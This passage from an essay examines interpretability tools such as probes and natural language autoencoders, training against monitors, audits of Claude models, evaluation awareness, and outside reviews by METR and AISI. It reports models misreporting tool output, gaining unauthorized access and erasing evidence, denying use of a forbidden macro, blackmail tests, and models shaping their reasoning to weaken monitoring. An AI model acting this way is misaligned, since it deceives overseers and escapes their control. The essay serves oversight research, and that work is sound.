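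Prasad and colleagues looked for several possible losses. The model made as many factual claims per answer as before, so it hadn't just become vaguer. Its scores on most standard benchmarks hardly changed, though a test of general knowledge fell from 69.2 to 67.2 percent. The reward probes worked about as well on the trained model as on the frozen copy, but the researchers acknowledge that this might not hold with more training.

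Training against a monitor can make the monitor less informative, so critics want developers to keep interpretability tools out of training. Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who in 2025 called their use in training "The Most Forbidden Technique". The critics argue that a good interpretability result is better evidence that a model is safe if developers never train on such results.

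The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda defends this line of research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). Nanda argues that some things developers care about may be easier to specify from a model's internals than from its output, such as whether it behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. All training relies on imperfect stand-ins for what developers want, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to allow this for behaviour and forbid it for internals. Nanda also doubts that checking a model by its internals is worth much yet, since no existing lie detector for models seems trustworthy. One critic replied that developers will tend to use a profitable method until somebody shows that it does harm, which wrongly puts the burden of proof on those who suspect harm.

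A team from ETH Zurich and Tübingen tested this in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). In one experiment, they used probes for dishonesty to train Qwen3-14B and updated the probes as the model changed. The model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, on a test of whether it contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure. Its scores on general benchmarks held up, and its answers stayed coherent. A new probe could still detect dishonesty almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training.

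The team also trained two models that readily complied with harmful requests. Their answers remained very harmful when the probes stayed fixed, but updating the probes made the answers much less harmful. New probes could still detect harmfulness about as well as before. However, the models almost never learned to refuse. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one interpreted "bomb" as a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers were broken text. In this case, the models stayed readable but lost the ability to answer harmful requests sensibly. The team had selected versions that kept at least 95 percent of their benchmark performance, but the benchmarks didn't test that ability.

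Nanda had expected regularly updated probes to do more damage to later monitoring than fixed ones. These results count against that expectation, but only for simple probes for the same property in the same kind of text. They don't show whether a verbalizer or an SAE would still work, or what would happen under stronger training. For now, a developer who uses one tool as a reward should audit the model with other tools that were kept out of the training.

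## What audits of released models show

A developer audits a model shortly before deciding whether to release it, so a misleading summary could do more harm here than in an experiment. The evidence is also harder to judge, because an audit has no control group and outsiders mostly know only what the developer chooses to publish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe several cases from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in which NLA text helped, but they don't report how many leads came to nothing, so their cases, like those in Scott's book, can show how something happens but not how often.

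### Faults that auditors investigated with NLAs

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The Russian example came from a conversation that involved suicide and self-harm, so a reply the user couldn't read might have done real damage. The fault was visible without an interpretability tool, but the auditors didn't know its cause. They ran the NLA over the conversation and found that its output mentioned Russian before the user's message reached "vodka", the most obvious cue. When they changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

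The auditors then counted mentions of languages in the NLA's text for five conversations, one for each language. The language of the eventual reply appeared well before the model began writing in it, while other foreign languages hardly appeared. The verbalizer was therefore probably not just mentioning foreign languages at random.

The NLA's text suggested that the model had decided early, and on little evidence, what the user's native language was, but it didn't explain why. The auditors guessed that the training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, and then found cases of this. Such examples could easily teach a model to reply in a foreign language. Retraining the model without them to see whether the foreign replies stop would be a stronger test, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report doing this.

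Another fault appeared in automated tests, where Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored surprising results from tools. In one conversation, the user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model had been told that users could not see the tool's output and that it should report results accurately. It answered 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned 492.

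A test that checked only the final answer would have passed this reply. But a model that misreports its tools could also hide a failed safety check, so the auditors wanted to know what had happened. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and gone back to that instead of using the tool's answer.

The auditors checked this with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. The model drew on both when it replied, but more strongly on its earlier answer, which ended in 91. The graph did not depend on the NLA's text, so it was a separate check on where the answer had come from.

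The NLA's text could not settle whether the model meant to deceive the user. It referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The auditors concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. This is plausible, but it relies on the absence of references to deception at earlier tokens, and an NLA can easily miss something. A manager who heard only that the readout mentioned deception would have gotten a much more alarming account.

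Opus 4.6 kept writing 48 as the answer to a problem although its own working repeatedly gave 24, a fault the auditors called "answer thrashing". When they began investigating, they already suspected that the model had memorised maths problems with wrong answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs helped trace the behaviour to the training data. However, people who expect a certain explanation may find support for it in vague text.

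Bazzani and Mossing mention a more serious case in an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The model devised a way to gain access rights it was not supposed to have, then removed the evidence. The NLA's text described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection and parts of the method as deliberately innocent-looking. The record of the model's actions was enough to establish the unauthorized access and the clean-up, so the NLA was needed only as evidence of the motive.

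### Unspoken suspicion of a test

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the NLA's text included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If the model suspected a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would act in a real situation.

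To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and ran the NLA on them. A language-model grader then judged whether each of the 50 resulting texts showed awareness of a test. One positive was enough to flag the transcript. Two of the researchers graded 186 texts by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 percent of them.

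They applied the measure to seven evaluations of alignment and nine of capability and, for comparison, to 50 real coding sessions. It flagged two of the sessions, both conversations about designing evaluations. The team took this 4 percent as a rough noise level and counted ten evaluations above 5 percent. In seven of those, the model had never voiced any suspicion. With only 50 sessions, the true noise level could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 percent, so the 5 percent threshold is not firm. But Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, gives a rate below 1 percent for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai and 26 percent for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark.

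These percentages depend heavily on the number of tokens sampled. If each text has the same independent chance $p$ of a positive grade, the share of transcripts flagged is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{50}$$

A $p$ of only about 0.6 percent then gives a share of 26 percent. With the same $p$, sampling 25 tokens would flag 14 percent of transcripts, and sampling 100 would flag 45 percent. Real suspicions probably cluster, so the exact figures would differ, but sampling more tokens would still flag more transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their rule arbitrary and recommend the measure only for comparing evaluations or conditions.

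Nobody can observe what a model believes, so the researchers changed the conditions and checked whether the measure changed as a belief should. One check compared evaluations with real use. The real conversations included some that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or attempted jailbreaks, which look more like a safety test, and the measure stayed low on those too.

In another check, the team steered the model towards or away from awareness that it was being tested. They found the steering direction by telling the model in a prompt that it was being tested and comparing its activations with those on a matched control prompt. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards awareness raised the measure and steering away lowered it.

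They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more natural. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

On the blackmail test, however, the measure was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model wrote that it suspected a test. Sampling explains part of this gap. If the written suspicion takes up 20 tokens of a 4,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens has only about a 22 percent chance of including any of it. But the NLA's text for tokens right next to the written suspicion also did not mention it, and sampling can't explain that. A low reading is therefore poor evidence that a model did not suspect a test.

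Šekrst and Geld accept that some state in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they doubt that anyone has shown it to be a belief. A state that encoded how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would respond the same way to all three manipulations.

Rewriting the prompts doesn't rule out this objection, because it changed how artificial they looked. Some of the grading also fits the objection, since the grader counted the phrase "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, although a model could recognise a format without believing anything about why someone had sent the question. The steering result is harder to explain by formatting, because the steering direction came from a statement about testing. But that direction might represent the topic of testing rather than a belief about the current conversation, and the two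 coding sessions flagged by mistake were about testing.

Researchers could separate these possibilities with prompts whose format is misleading about whether the model is being tested. A student might paste in a real exam question in benchmark format, or a test might look like an ordinary chat even though the model had been told it was a test. If the measure followed the format, Šekrst and Geld would be right.

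An overseer could also ask the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because asking invites the model to think about the question afresh, and because a deceptive model might lie. They acknowledge that a probe might work as well. A probe would take far less compute, but they don't report a comparison.

### Readings of internals in system cards

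Anthropic reports findings like these in its system cards, the documents that describe how it tested a new model. In the summary of the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Anyone with the transcripts can check the actions, but the summary alone doesn't give readers a way to check the claim about awareness.

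Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, uses analyses of the model's internals to help judge how far to trust the behavioural tests. It places them under the heading "Reliability of this alignment assessment". The card also raises Anthropic's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so it was based on models' behaviour rather than on analyses of their internals.

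Anthropic tried to measure whether suspicion of a test affects the behaviour of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect the suspicion to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the model's system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the suspicion's effect on the model's behaviour.

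The objection is a good one and also applies to the score. Saying that a suspicion shaped a choice implies a claim about what the model would have done without it. In the trial by Karvonen and colleagues, NLAs, SAEs and activation oracles did not help agents judge claims of this kind. Anthropic could test the claim more directly by counting bad behaviour with and without steering that suppresses the model's awareness of tests. Its team had already used such steering on nine alignment evaluations in the Opus 4.6 audit. The comparison would give an estimate of the suspicion's effect, as long as the steering changed little else.

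### Outside reviewers

Scott includes a weak civil society among his four conditions for disaster. Outside reviewers are the closest thing a model has to an organised civil society, but how much they can do depends on what the developer shows them. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, used an unredacted report and other materials from Anthropic to examine the company's case that Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the report presented its evidence clearly on the whole, but wanted more analysis in places. The process also affected the public record, since METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the published report to resemble a later version that Anthropic had shared privately.

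METR had less material to work with in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during that process.

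Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic bases this claim on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the particular way it trained these models, and its alignment assessment. Readings of the models' internals would be part of the alignment assessment. The report lists as one limitation that awareness of evaluations may be more common than Anthropic believes.

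Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was probably low, which they attributed mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Nonpublic examples also lowered their opinion of Anthropic's monitoring.

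Someone who read only the public version would therefore have had a higher opinion of the monitoring than METR did. METR had only a document, not the model, so it could not rerun a readout or test a feature label. It could still use Anthropic's own report to dispute Anthropic's reasoning, much as the wire makers had used the government's figures against a tax. METR expects later reviews to have different terms because Anthropic has since announced greater access for independent evaluators.

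*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, describes how models in use are typically monitored. One AI agent reviews another's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) describe monitoring in the same terms in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. Neither description includes activations, so reading a model's internals does not yet seem to be a standard part of monitoring.

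That may change. Taylor and colleagues find that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. In AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among its most capable models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. As written reasoning becomes less reliable, overseers will need to rely more on readings of model internals but will have less independent evidence to check them against.

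### From the paper to the headlines

Anthropic's announcement of NLAs, subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", came out on the same day as the technical paper. In it, Anthropic writes that activations encode Claude's thoughts and that NLAs, unlike earlier tools, literally speak for themselves. The paper is more cautious and states that training does not explicitly encourage explanations to be faithful. When Mythos Preview used a forbidden macro and wrote that it had not, the NLA's text "suggests", according to the paper, that the model was reasoning about a grader, whereas the announcement says that NLAs "revealed" that Claude was thinking about how to avoid detection.

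The announcement also presents the numbers differently. It says that, according to NLAs, on 26 percent of SWE-bench problems Claude is aware that it is being evaluated, but it does not mention that this figure depends on an arbitrary rule. It also leaves the anomaly out of its description of the blackmail test. It reports that NLAs "succeeded" in the auditing game, where they raised the auditor's win rate from under 3 percent to 12–15 percent.

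Šekrst and Geld slightly oversimplify when they call the paper careful and the announcement not careful. The announcement warns that explanations can be wrong, including about the model's reasoning, and recommends looking for themes and confirming them by other methods. The paper's abstract refers to cases where Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was in an evaluation, which is the point in dispute.

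The press coverage was less cautious than either. Šekrst and Geld cite the Japanese news site GIGAZINE, which described NLAs as converting AI models' thoughts into language, and the Chinese outlet 36Kr, which described them as revealing large models' actual thoughts. A reader of either description would not expect invented names and quotations. Šekrst and Geld fear that a regulator who reads such coverage will treat an NLA's text as testimony and the absence of incriminating text as exoneration. The second mistake is probably more dangerous, since the NLA could miss a suspicion that the model had just written down.

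### Has a decision rested on a summary alone?

No published case clearly shows a developer releasing, delaying or retraining a model because of a readable summary alone, but the public record can't rule it out. Anthropic's published summaries give findings and a risk rating without showing how much each finding counted towards the rating. The effect of a reassuring readout is especially hard to trace, because people usually respond to one by doing nothing.

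Anthropic's advice to confirm what NLAs suggest also works best for ordinary faults. Auditors could look for mistranslated training examples or graph how a model reached an arithmetic answer. Šekrst and Geld point out that auditors of a released model have no known answer to check against when the question is whether it has a hidden aim or believes it is being tested. If overseers do rely on a summary alone, it will most likely be to judge whether a model's good behaviour in tests was genuine.

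Developers could make this easier to judge by publishing the raw readout and the result of any independent check for each claim about a model's internals. They could also state whether the risk rating would have changed without that claim.
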